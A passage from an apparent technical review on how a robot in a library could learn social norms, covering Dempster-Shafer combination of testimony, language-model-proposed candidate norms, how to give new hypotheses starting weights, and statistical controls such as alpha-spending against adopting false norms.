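Here m₁ and m₂ are the weights from the two statements, and K is the total weight that the rule discards. If a bus driver says "you may eat on the bus" and a friend says "you should not", K is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That leaves 0.09 for optional, 0.09 for forbidden and 0.01 uncommitted. Dividing each by 1 − K = 0.19 gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. The table continues the example with three more speakers.

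| Statement about eating on the bus | Interval for "optional" | Interval for "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: "You may" | [0.90, 1.00] | [0.00, 0.10] |
| Friend: "You should not" | [0.47, 0.53] | [0.47, 0.53] |
| Second friend: "Do not" | [0.08, 0.09] | [0.91, 0.92] |
| Stranger: "You should" | [0.08, 0.08] | [0.84, 0.85] |
| Sign: "You can" | [0.48, 0.48] | [0.48, 0.48] |

The program accepts an evaluation when the midpoint of its interval reaches 0.9. After three statements, it would therefore accept that the bus company's passengers may not eat, because two friends said so, even though the driver disagreed. The rule produces such a firm conclusion because it assumes that the statements are independent and equally reliable. If the second friend was only repeating the first, the program has counted one opinion twice.

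Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 simple sentences that express norms and 135 that don't, including near misses such as "Karli yelled in the library". It found every norm and raised four false alarms, a precision of 0.96. Afterwards it correctly answered all 47 questions about what people should do and all 47 about what they usually do. These questions covered norms the program had just read in short, tidy sentences, so the results show that it stored and combined the statements correctly, but not that it could follow a real conversation.

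The program takes all its behaviours and contexts from a large but fixed knowledge base, so it can learn new norms but not new concepts. It merges records only if they have the same behaviour and context, so a ban on calls in the library and another on calls in the reading room would stay separate, although the first covers the second.

### Rules for combining testimony

In 2024 the same researchers developed the approach into a formal theory with six axioms:

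- Agreement between speakers should strengthen a conclusion.
- The order in which the learner combines statements should not matter.
- Neither should the way it groups them.
- Counting the same statement again should add nothing.
- No speaker's statement should completely cancel another's.
- The learner should never believe two incompatible things, such as that shoes are both required and forbidden.

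Dempster's rule satisfies the first three axioms but not, by itself, the next two. To avoid double counting, the learner tracks which statements it has already combined. To stop one speaker from silencing the others, it always leaves some weight uncommitted (0.1 by default). Pepper shows why this is necessary, because an interval of [1, 1] has no uncommitted weight, so no later answer could change it under Dempster's rule. The sixth axiom holds if the learner accepts only evaluations whose midpoint is above 0.5, because two incompatible evaluations can't both have midpoints that high.

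The axioms about order and double counting are sensible if the norm stays the same. But if the library changes its rules, the newest notice should count for more than the old ones. The learner could do this by treating older statements as less reliable before combining them.

Olson and Forbus prefer belief functions, the intervals of Dempster-Shafer theory, to ordinary probabilities, partly because priors for norms would be hard to obtain. They also want to represent ambiguous evidence without having to split it between possible interpretations. For example, if a child in a restaurant sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor and nobody objects, a belief function can assign the weight of that evidence to "optional or obligatory" as a single option.

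These advantages are limited. A Bayesian learner can also treat the scene as about equally likely under either norm, so that the evidence doesn't favour one over the other. A learner that uses belief functions doesn't have to guess priors, but it does have to guess how reliable each speaker is. The 2024 theory suggests that listeners estimate reliability by asking how often they would speak truthfully in the speaker's situation, for example with a boss watching. A new robot has no such experience to go on, a limitation noted in the theory.

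*Language and Experience* (2025) offers a way to put statements and behaviour on the same scale. It describes a learner that works out the rules of simulated worlds from its own experience and from other players' advice. For each possible set of rules, a language model estimates how likely a speaker who believed those rules would be to give that advice. The learner uses this estimate as a likelihood, just as it does for events it has seen. If a librarian were 20 times as likely to say "please take that to the lobby" under N2 as with no norm, the remark would multiply the odds of N2 by 20, about as much as three lobby calls. The individual estimates can be inaccurate as long as their ratios are about right.

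### Language models as a source of candidates

A language model can also propose the norms themselves. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with the weighted samples that Saad and colleagues used for time series. Each hypothesis is a short sentence and a Python program that implements it. The sentence determines the prior, with shorter sentences more probable, and the learner computes the likelihood by running the program and comparing its output with the evidence. When a new observation arrives, the language model reads it along with the earlier observations and the current hypotheses, then rewrites hypotheses that fit poorly or suggests new ones. The learner then reweights and resamples the hypotheses, much as Saad and colleagues do.

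A grammar search at N1 proposes N2 only about once in 45 steps, because its changes are random. A language model that reads "six calls, all from the lobby" might well propose "calls only in the lobby" on its first try. That sentence's program would mark the lobby as allowed and other places as forbidden, so the robot could calculate the likelihood of each call with the same formula as before.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method as a model of human thinking, so most of their results measure how closely it resembles people. In one task, people saw examples of a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. With five proposals per example, the method matched people's average accuracy on 250 such rules better than an earlier program that searched up to 500,000. On 70 of the 100 easier rules, it also followed people's progress from example to example more closely than the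 two alternatives. A language model alone did not solve the task.

Another task is more worrying for norm learning, because the order of the evidence affected what people concluded. People saw the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 one at a time and guessed which other numbers belonged with them. When 31 came second, they tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick to it. When 31 came near the end, they settled on multiples of three and ignored it. The method made the same mistakes. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same answer in either order, but a learner that keeps few hypotheses may drop the right one before the evidence for it arrives. The effect was stronger in people distracted by a second task, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced this by cutting the number of hypotheses from 70 to 20. A norm learner should therefore keep more hypotheses than a good model of a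 person would, and occasionally look for new ones using all the evidence so far.

The method can also choose what evidence to collect. In Zendo, a game where players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a secret rule, it predicted people's answers better than a Bayesian model designed for that game. In a simulated shop, it used expected information gain to choose questions for customers, and it found the product they wanted more often than ordinary prompting did. Because the list of products was fixed, this experiment tested how the method chooses questions but not how it proposes candidates.

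### Learning new words

A language model mainly adds an open vocabulary. It can generate the norm "no calls from the desk during exams" even if the robot's grammar has no word for exams. But to score this norm, the robot needs a way to test whether an exam was taking place during each call.

The test could be a program that checks the exam timetable, or a language model that looks for an "exam in progress" sign in a picture. It could also be learned from examples. Pepper learned what a kitchen looks like from pictures and a name typed by the experimenter, without anyone having to define "kitchen". Learning from examples is especially useful for concepts peculiar to one community, because a language model may not understand them, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn concepts the language model doesn't already understand.

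Old observations may lack the detail that the new word requires. Suppose exams take place 10% of the time, and the robot has recorded only where people phoned. It can average over whether an exam was taking place, but then a desk call lowers the odds of the exam norm by only 9%, and a lobby call raises them by about 4.5%. If the robot knew that an exam was taking place, a desk call would lower the odds by 90%, and a lobby call would raise them by 45%. The old record therefore provides little evidence about the new norm, and the robot would do better to watch the next exam or ask a librarian.

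It could avoid some of this by keeping fuller records than its current norms need, such as pictures or written descriptions of each call. Pepper discarded its images to save memory, and the simplest odds learner discards every observation after using it. Both choices make sense when the vocabulary is fixed but are a disadvantage when it can grow. Detailed records of visitors also raise privacy concerns, which may limit how long a robot in a library can keep them.

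### Systems that come close to learning social norms

Few systems have applied this method to social behaviour. The closest is ROTE, from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is based on the assumption that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as "wait for the green light, then go". A language model writes several programs that could explain what a person has done, and ROTE weights them by how well they predict each action. The action that a program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the others share the remaining ε, which works much like the non-compliance rate in the library. ROTE predicted behaviour up to 50% more accurately than competing methods in a grid world and a household simulator, and it predicted human players in the grid world about as well as people did.

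However, ROTE learns what people do, not what they are required to do. If people phone only in certain places, it can't distinguish a norm from a preference for good reception. A norm learner could keep two versions of each program, one treating the behavior as a habit and the other as a norm. Both would make the same predictions about where people phone, but different predictions about what happens when someone phones elsewhere.

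Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, study norms more directly, but retrospectively. In their experiment, 58 pairs of people repeatedly chose spaces in a virtual car park and discussed their plans by text. A pair paid a high price if both people chose the same space and got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. One pair's rule was to find the cheapest colour with at least two free spaces and take turns getting the cheaper space.

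A language model turned each pair's messages and early choices into five programs. The best-fitting programs scored 0.66 on average at matching the pairs' later choices, compared with 0.045 for choosing at random. On a subset of pairs, programs written by trained people scored 0.56. Yu and Thompson had not expected a perfect score, since people sometimes depart from the plans they describe. Such departures are another reason to check what people say about their norms against what they do.

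Wynn and colleagues applied language models to norms as evidence arrived. After each debate, one component of their system writes down its best guess at the group's norm, along with guesses about each member's beliefs, and then revises it. But it works from one guess at a time and doesn't calculate how probable that guess is. A full learner would need to combine this focus on norms with ROTE's weighted collection of programs.

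### Familiar norms come first

A language model tends to suggest norms that are common in the text it learned from. This helps in an ordinary library, but it could mislead the robot in a community with unusual norms. Chan and Cotterell found a similar bias in program induction. They tested six language models on 1,114 hidden functions and grouped each model's suggested programs by what the programs did. The highest-weighted group was right much less often than its weight implied. The learner also stopped as soon as one group held more than half the weight, so it often settled on a wrong program too early. Even so, it was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model that chose its own questions and when to stop.

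They also proved that when the learner updates exactly and all the answers are correct, it returns the wrong program only if some wrong group started with more weight than the right one and fits every answer. The learner can therefore still find an unfamiliar norm. If each answer eliminates at least half the remaining weight, a norm that starts with probability 1 in 10 needs at most three answers to gain more than half the weight, and one that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs at most nine.

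It is much worse if the language model never suggests the norm at all, because scoring can't select a norm that isn't among the candidates. With 20 independent suggestions, a norm that the model produces one time in 10 has an 88% chance of appearing at least once, but one that it produces one time in 1,000 has only a 2% chance.

There is some evidence of this bias with norms too. Wynn and colleagues suggest that their components may track patterns the language model already produces fluently, more than the behaviour the group enforces. The components also mistook individual habits for norms. In one case the only real norm was to include a particular symbol, but the written guess also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which were individual members' habits. Components that took sanctions into account copied fewer habits, but still copied some.

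Language models can also be slow to drop a norm they have suggested. Li and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this norm through 173 such moves that went unpunished, until it was punished itself. Every violation in that simulation brings an immediate public sanction, so one unpunished move was enough to refute the norm. This is a good reason to have the language model propose norms and use a formula to score them.

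The bias seems to affect finding a norm more than obeying one. *LUDIUS* (2026) tested language models that control household robots by reversing some familiar house rules and stating the new ones explicitly. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had followed the original rules, it also followed the reversed ones. Telling a robot an unusual norm can therefore work well even when the robot would be unlikely to think of it.

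Without such help, the learner can show the language model the observations that its current norms fail to explain and ask for norms unlike those already on the list. It can also reserve some places for candidates from a grammar search, which has different biases. For example, a grammar gives no reason to favor "calls only in the lobby" over "calls only at the desk".

Language models also tend to suggest the same norm in different words. Chan and Cotterell handle this by running every program on a sample of inputs and merging those that give the same outputs. A robot could do the same with a set of imagined phone calls, but the calls have to be varied enough to distinguish different norms. If they all take place in the morning, the robot will merge "calls only in the lobby" with "calls only in the lobby, except in the evening".

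### Vague norms and mistaken judgments

A norm stated in words can be so vague that it fits anything. "Phone considerately" could fit a call from the lobby, the desk or an empty reading room. If the robot asks a language model whether each call was considerate and the answer is always "yes", it might give every call a probability of 0.9 and wrongly conclude that the norm explains the library very well. The probabilities of the three places must add up to 1, but these add up to 2.7. Under a norm that allows all three places, the robot can give each only 1/3, exactly as if there were no norm. To score norms fairly, the robot must fix what each one allows before looking at what people did.

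A program makes that commitment automatically, but some norms are hard to write as programs. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses hypotheses written in plain words instead. One language model writes the hypotheses, and another uses them to predict what will happen next. The hypotheses score well if the second model gives a high probability to what actually happens, so a vague hypothesis that doesn't help with prediction gains little. In a simulated world where water makes seeds grow and plants feed animals, the hypotheses improved predictions for every type of event. The learner did worse on complex events when it explored at random. Concentrating only on the hardest events didn't work well either, because the learner's evidence was then too uniform.

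The method still favours familiar hypotheses because it accepts or rejects each suggestion by comparing scores alone. This would sample hypotheses correctly only if the language model were equally likely to suggest a change and its reverse. Cranefield and Dhiman's acceptance ratio corrects for any difference between these two probabilities, but the correction is harder to calculate when a language model makes the suggestions. Chan and Cotterell approximate the correction from the probabilities that the model gives to the code it writes.

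Finally, the learner may misjudge whether someone complied. A program can contain a bug, and a language model may misread a scene. Suppose N2 is in force and the robot mistakes one lobby call in ten for a call from elsewhere. The log odds of N2 then grow about 40% more slowly. If the robot misjudges more than about a quarter of lobby calls, the odds of N2 fall over time, even though it is the true norm.

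If the errors are random, the robot can allow for them. It could have people check a sample of its judgments, estimate the error rate and include that rate in the likelihood, so that one apparent violation counts less heavily against a norm. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the language model always classifies the seats just inside the lobby doors as outside the lobby, everyone who phones there will appear to break N2. The robot may then add an exception for those seats that fits its records perfectly.

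## Giving a new candidate its starting weight

Suppose the library robot has obtained N2, "calls only in the lobby", from its grammar, a librarian or a language model. Before comparing N2 with N1, the robot has to give N2 a starting probability. Bayes' rule can't supply one, because it only revises existing probabilities. If the robot treats the missing value as zero, N2 will stay at zero however many lobby calls the robot sees.

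*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the problem with a food inspector. She assumes that 1% of dishes from a careful kitchen carry salmonella, and 20% from a careless one. She orders five dishes and all five test positive. This has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a careless one, so she becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

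The five results already favor contaminated strips over a careless kitchen, so she doesn't need to order a sixth dish. If the two explanations were equally likely to begin with, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if contamination was a thousand times less likely to begin with, it is now about three times as probable. But Bayes' rule alone doesn't allow this conclusion, because contamination wasn't among her hypotheses when she started.

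### Where the weight could come from

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the named hypotheses is true. A new hypothesis gets its starting probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the other named hypotheses stay the same.

The main objection is that a catch-all makes no predictions. To update it after a lobby call, the robot would need the probability of that call under norms nobody has thought of. Shimony responded by giving the catch-all no number. A robot that needs a number could use the counting model described earlier as an alarm. That model predicts the place of each call from the calls seen so far. It gives six lobby calls in a row a probability of 0.036, nearly three times their probability under N1, so the reserve would grow when the listed norms explain the calls badly.

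Another philosopher, John Earman, worried that later newcomers would get too little starting weight. If the reserve starts at 0.2 and each newcomer takes half of what is left, the tenth gets only 0.0002. This seems less serious than it sounds, because even if N1 held the other 0.8, each lobby call would nearly double the newcomer's weight relative to N1's, and 13 in a row would put the newcomer ahead.

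Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, approach the problem through a theory of choice. They build the possible states of the world from the actions and consequences a person knows about, and each state assigns one consequence to every action. Two actions and two consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. In one of their examples, Columbus could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a continent he didn't know existed.

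Reverse Bayesianism assumes that people's preferences between lotteries with known chances stay the same when they discover something new. This and related assumptions about consistent choice imply that new possibilities take probability from all the old ones in proportion to how much each had. If Columbus had thought reaching India twice as likely as turning back, he should still think so after learning that there might be a continent in between. The name comes from the contrast with ordinary Bayesian updating, which rules possibilities out and shares their probability among the rest. The rule preserves the ratios among the old possibilities but doesn't determine how much probability the new one gets.

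In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson examine whether learners should always keep these ratios. According to Stefánsson's summary for a seminar at Stockholm University, they conclude that the rule doesn't hold in general, although a more restricted version does.

Keeping the old ratio between two candidates can be a mistake. Suppose the robot in the library judges N1 to be 4.6 times as probable as "no norm", and then realises that phones may have no signal in the reading room. That would explain the absence of calls there even if there were no norm, so "no norm" should become more probable relative to N1.

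The robot can avoid the mistake by first noticing that "no norm" had meant "no norm, and phones work everywhere". It can then keep the ratio between N1 and this narrower hypothesis, and give the signal problem its own weight. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, similarly separates two steps in response to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. A person first revises the set of possibilities, then extends their beliefs to cover it.

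Two other papers relax the theory. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. Schipper (2025) considers someone who has several sets of starting probabilities and relies on the one they trust most. A discovery can change which set they trust most, so the ratios between the probabilities they use may change even though the ratios within each set stay the same.

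### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism combines the catch-all with fixed ratios. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior, τ, and its likelihood are both left as unknown symbols. The probabilities of N1 and "no norm" then contain these unknowns, but they cancel when the robot divides one probability by the other. The "silent" version leaves the catch-all out of the calculation and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the named hypotheses.

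Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid. The learner stays silent until a new hypothesis arrives. It then gives that hypothesis the prior it would have had at the start, works out how well the hypothesis explains the old evidence, rescales the other hypotheses and goes silent again. One could object that such a learner only says what to believe if the truth is on its list. They accept this limitation in order to leave room for new hypotheses.

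Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, raise a more serious objection. An ordinary Bayesian learner with the true hypothesis on its list will almost certainly come to predict correctly, but an open-minded one may not. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the learner already has this hypothesis. If people keep proposing new hypotheses under which the next toss must be tails, and the learner gives each one a weight of 15%, then its probability for tails will keep returning to at least 15% and never settle at 10%.

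Limiting the total prior for newcomers doesn't solve this, because someone can tailor a hypothesis to the outcomes already seen. After ten typical tosses of that coin, a hypothesis tailored to predict all ten with certainty needs a prior of only about 1 in 200 to reach a posterior of 10%. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a sequence of such newcomers whose priors keep shrinking but whose posteriors stay large enough to spoil the predictions.

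Their solution is to treat each new candidate as though it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner itself did. The candidate therefore enters with the prior share of the probability that the learner chose for it, whatever the old evidence. If new candidates also draw on a limited reserve, then once the true hypothesis has joined the list, the learner's predictions of the next observation converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. The proof covers observations with two possible outcomes and a single true hypothesis, so it doesn't directly cover a community with several norms in force. If new candidates stop arriving, all the versions converge and the special treatment isn't needed.

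### Three kinds of bookkeeping

The work needed to admit N2 depends on how the robot stores its scores. After six lobby calls, the odds favor N1 over no norm by 4.6 to 1. If these are the only two hypotheses, their probabilities are 0.823 and 0.177.

| Bookkeeping | No norm | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that add up to 1 | 0.177 becomes 0.159 | 0.823 becomes 0.741 | Starts at 0.10 |
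| Odds against no norm | Stays at 1 | Stays at 4.6 | Starts at 0.05 |
| Uncertainty intervals | Has no interval | Unchanged | Starts at [0, 1] |

**Probabilities.** If N2 enters with probability *p*, the robot multiplies every old probability by 1 − *p*. Here *p* is 0.10, so each old probability shrinks by a tenth and N1 remains 4.6 times as probable as no norm, as reverse Bayesianism requires. The robot has to change every old entry, but each change takes only one multiplication.

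Giving N2 a weight of 0.10 after the six calls is equivalent to giving it a much smaller prior before the first one. The calls are about 482 times as probable under N2 as under no norm, so N2 would have needed starting odds of only about 1 to 770 against no norm to reach 0.10. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that any weight chosen now corresponds to some earlier prior in this way, as long as what has already happened is possible under the new candidate.

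**Odds.** The robot writes down a starting value for N2 and changes nothing else, so the ratios among old candidates stay fixed automatically.

Cranefield and colleagues gave all their norms the same starting odds and regarded the exact value as unimportant, because they only wanted to know which norms ranked highest. The value matters when a norm is added later, because N2's starting odds determine how far behind N1 it begins. The individual odds also don't show how much belief the whole list has received. If exactly one hypothesis could be true, 1,932 norms at odds of 0.5 would imply a starting probability of about 0.1% that there was no norm. Each new candidate admitted at the same odds would then make "no norm" less probable, even though the odds already on the list stayed the same.

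With interval weights, a new candidate starts at [0, 1], so the robot doesn't have to invent a prior for it. But the robot still has to decide whether to phone from the desk, and that interval doesn't help.

Adding norms is computationally demanding because each one doubles the frame, the set of true-or-false combinations. With *k* norms there are 2^*k* combinations, so 6 norms give 64 and 14 give 16,384. To add a norm, the robot splits each combination into one where the new norm holds and one where it doesn't. It assigns the evidence for the old combination to the pair as a group, which leaves the old intervals unchanged.

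Sarathy and colleagues limit this growth by grouping norms in a frame only if they share the same context and operator. With six permissions for each room, adding a seventh for the library would increase that room's frame from 64 combinations to 128 and leave the boardroom's unchanged. If all 12 permissions shared a frame, adding another would increase it from 4,096 combinations to 8,192. Their data format also allows "unknown" as an answer, so the robot can mark a new norm as unknown in observations made before anyone asked about it.

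### Whether old observations should count

Suppose the robot admits N2 at odds of 0.05 after the six lobby calls. If it now scores N2 on those calls, each call multiplies its odds by 2.8, and N2 reaches about 24 to 1, well ahead of N1. If it scores N2 only on later calls, N2 needs seven more lobby calls to overtake N1, when its odds are about 67 and N1's are about 63.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's method gives an intermediate result. The robot's own predictions made the six calls 3.8 times as probable as the no-norm hypothesis did. The method treats N2 as if it had predicted the calls equally well, which raises its odds from 0.05 to 0.19.

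| Treatment of the six old calls | Odds of N2 on admission | Further lobby calls needed to overtake N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score N2 on them | 24 | None |
| Credit N2 with the robot's own record | 0.19 | 5 |
| Ignore them | 0.05 | 7 |

Rescoring gives the same result as having N2 on the list from the start, provided the robot would have given N2 a weight of 0.05 before seeing any calls. The usual complaint about rescoring is that it uses the data twice, because the six calls that led the robot to think of N2 are then counted as evidence for it. Whether this does any harm depends on where the 0.05 came from.

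A generous starting weight does harm when the robot would never have singled out the candidate in advance. Consider a rule that specifies the place for each of the first six calls, the lobby every time. It explains the record as well as N2 does, so with starting odds of 0.05 it would also reach 24 to 1. But there are 729 possible sequences of six calls to three places, and the robot could have written a similar rule for any of them. If each of these rules had odds of 0.05 before anyone phoned, together they would be 36 times as probable as no norm.

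A fairer method divides the 0.05 among all the rules of the same kind that the robot might have proposed. Each of the 729 lists then starts at about 0.00007, and rescoring raises the matching one to only 0.03. N2 is one of just three rules of its kind, along with "calls only at the desk" and "calls only in the reading room", so it starts at about 0.017. Rescoring still raises it to 8 to 1, ahead of N1.

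A grammar does this division automatically, because it assigns every norm a prior without looking at the calls. A language model that has read the calls doesn't, and it is hard to count the norms it would have suggested if the calls had been different. The robot could instead show the model only part of the record and score its suggestions on the rest. If the model suggested N2 after seeing three of the six calls, and the robot scored N2 on the other three, N2 would reach 1.1 to 1 and need three more lobby calls to pass N1.

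Ignoring the old calls avoids using them twice, but the robot makes half its own calls from the desk while it waits for new ones. Seven lobby calls may take only a morning to observe. For a norm about exams or fire alarms, seven new relevant observations could take years, so ignoring the old ones would make the norm almost impossible to learn.

The methods also need different amounts of memory:

- To rescore a newcomer, the robot must keep its observations in enough detail. Three totals, one for each place, are enough for N2, but an evening exception also needs the time of each call.
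- To start fresh, it needs no record at all, only the current odds.
- To use Sterkenburg and de Heide's method, it needs only the current weights. It gives the newcomer a share *p* and scales the others by 1 − *p*, as in the bookkeeping with probabilities.

For a norm learner, rescoring seems best when the candidate's starting weight was fixed in advance, for example by a grammar. When the candidate was tailored to past observations and no unused ones are available, crediting it with the learner's own record is safer.

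### A list that changes after every question

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used rescoring to test how well language models update their beliefs. In one task, a model had to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Nobody could list every animal, so the model began with a varied set of at least 15. After each answer, a filter removed animals that no longer fitted, and the model suggested new ones that fitted all the answers so far.

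The model then rated how well each animal on the current list fit the full history of questions and answers, and the program scaled these ratings to add up to 1. Since every animal fits an empty history perfectly, this amounts to giving each one the same prior, whenever it joined the list.

Filbry and colleagues call the changing list "a necessary deviation from strict Bayesian updating". Under the strict rule, an animal missing from the list would have probability zero, and the list could only shrink. Their test doesn't measure any harm from this departure, because they compared each model's probabilities with exact Bayesian calculations that used the same changing list, the same equal priors and the model's own judgment of each answer. It shows how consistently a model updates within the list, but not whether newly added animals received sensible weights.

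Across games with 40 target animals, models that answered without reasoning first soon departed from the exact calculation. By the end, they gave the right animal a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian learner choosing its own questions did. Reasoning greatly reduced the errors, and Gemma-4-31B-it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The same models did better with a fixed list of eight invented proteins and all the necessary probabilities supplied. In a smaller example with four proteins, the correct probability of one protein after one experiment was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. In a harder version, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro not to simulate, and it gave two proteins a probability of zero when the correct values were 0.162 and 0.261. Later evidence could not have raised those probabilities, just as it can't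 raise the probability of a norm that starts at zero. When Gemini could run code, its answers were close to correct.

Equal priors are riskier for norms than for animals. Using the data twice probably does little harm in the guessing game, because an animal can't be tailored to the answers the way a rule can be written to list six phone calls. With norms, equal priors would give the list of six places as much weight as N2. Each rewording of N2 that the robot failed to merge would also get the same weight.

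The robot could instead ask a language model how plausible each new norm is, but it should ask about all the candidates in one conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. When the questions were in a single conversation, only 10% of scenarios had contradictions for Gemini and about 3% for Gemma.

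## Keeping what was learned stable as candidates are added

Once N2 has a starting weight, the library robot can score it like any other candidate. But each addition can disrupt what the robot has already learned. A new candidate may pass the adoption test by chance, or the robot may credit it with behaviour that another norm explains. Adding it may also make the robot's predictions worse for a while. And if the library changes its rules, the evidence for the old norm can slow the robot in learning the new one. Most of the remedies come from statistics and the theory of prediction. Their guarantees are proven mathematically, but few researchers have tried them on norms.

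### Norms that pass by luck

Suppose no norm governs phone calls, and the robot proposes N2 and scores it only on later calls. N2's multiplier, the factor by which its odds have changed since it was proposed, starts at 1. A lobby call, which has probability 1/3, multiplies it by 2.8, and any other call multiplies it by 0.1. The average factor is 1/3 × 2.8 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 1, so the multiplier behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%. For the same reason, the multiplier has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K, which is the earlier limit on chance adoptions. This bound is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Ville's work in 1939.

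The limit applies to each candidate separately. If the robot adopts a norm when its multiplier reaches 20, each candidate has at most a 5% chance of a false pass. The 1,932 candidates that Cranefield and colleagues scored could therefore produce up to about 97 false passes on average.

A learner with a growing list can't simply divide the 5% by the number of candidates, because it doesn't know how many there will be. It can instead raise the threshold as candidates arrive, requiring the *j*-th one to reach

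K = *j*(*j* + 1) ÷ 0.05.

The *j*-th candidate then has a false-pass probability of at most 0.05 ÷ [*j*(*j* + 1)]. Since 1 ÷ [*j*(*j* + 1)] equals 1/*j* − 1/(*j* + 1), successive terms cancel when the bounds are added, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many candidates are added.

| Place in the order of arrival | Threshold | Lobby calls in a row that N2 would need | Compliant calls in a row that N1 would need |
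|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| 10th | 2,200 | 8 | 21 |
| 100th | 202,000 | 12 | 33 |
| 1,932nd | About 75 million | 18 | 49 |

The threshold rises steeply but the waiting time doesn't, because each compliant call multiplies the evidence. A robot that knew in advance there would be 1,932 candidates could use a threshold of 38,640 for all of them. The rising threshold is lower than that for the first 43 candidates and higher for the rest.

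Statisticians call this method alpha-spending. Its main weakness, according to *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026), a paper on medical trials, is that later hypotheses get stricter tests and so are more likely to fail even when true. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) explains that Adaptive-Spending, one of the more powerful variants, relies on independent tests, whereas plain alpha-spending works regardless of how the tests depend on one another. Candidate norms often overlap and the robot scores them on the same calls, so the plain version is safer here.

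N2 needs twice as many calls just because the robot thought of it tenth, which seems unfair. The robot can avoid this by dividing the 5% according to plausibility instead of order of arrival. If a grammar gives N2 a prior of 1 in 15, its threshold is 20 × 15 = 300, which takes six lobby calls to reach. The total stays below 5% because the priors of all the norms in the grammar sum to at most 1. This amounts to adopting a norm when its odds reach 20, provided the starting odds of all candidates, including future ones, sum to at most 1.

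One of the guarantee's two conditions is that the evidence must not have shaped the candidate, as it shaped the rule that lists the places of six past calls. When evidence has shaped a candidate, the robot can keep two separate numbers for it. It uses the odds, which may include old evidence, to rank the candidate against others. To decide whether to adopt the candidate, it uses a multiplier that starts at 1 on the day the candidate is proposed.

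The other is a correct model of ordinary behaviour. If 80% of callers choose the lobby for its phone reception, a typical call multiplies the odds of N2 by about 1.44, and N2 will pass even the 75-million threshold after about 50 calls. A higher threshold only delays this mistake. To prevent it, the robot would need a better model of people's habits or evidence of disapproval.

When both conditions hold, Ville's inequality is often stricter than necessary. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the difference exactly. For a candidate scored against "no norm", with threshold *b* and a fixed number of calls,

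1 = *b* × (chance of a false pass) + (average overshoot) + (value left below the threshold).

The overshoot is the amount by which the multiplier exceeds *b* when it passes, or zero if it doesn't pass. The last term is the average multiplier, with cases that have passed counted as zero, and it equals the probability that the robot has not yet adopted a real norm. With a threshold of 20 and three calls, the terms for N2 are 0.741, 0.072 and 0.187. So if N2 is in force, there is an 18.7% chance that the robot won't have adopted it after three calls.

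Over an unlimited number of calls, the true chance of a false pass for N2 is about 4.1% at a threshold of 20 and would still be just under 5% at a threshold of 8. Lowering the threshold to 8 would help N2 only slightly, since three lobby calls in a row pass either threshold. If the first call comes from the desk, though, N2 would pass after five lobby calls after that instead of six.

### Allowing a few false norms

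A learner that expects to adopt many norms may tolerate a few false ones and could limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false norms among those it adopts. At a limit of 5%, about one adopted norm in 20 could be false. *SCORE* (2026) describes tests that control this rate for an unlimited stream of hypotheses. Each test accepts a discovery when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the part of the error budget assigned to that hypothesis. The tests don't need restrictive assumptions about how the hypotheses depend on one another.

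*Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) considers a situation closer to the library's, in which both hypotheses and data keep arriving. For example, a company comparing versions of a website may declare one version better, continue collecting data, or drop the comparison. Each time it declares a version better, it regains some of its error budget, which it can immediately use for other comparisons still under way. This helps prevent "alpha-death", where the budget runs so low that later discoveries are practically impossible.

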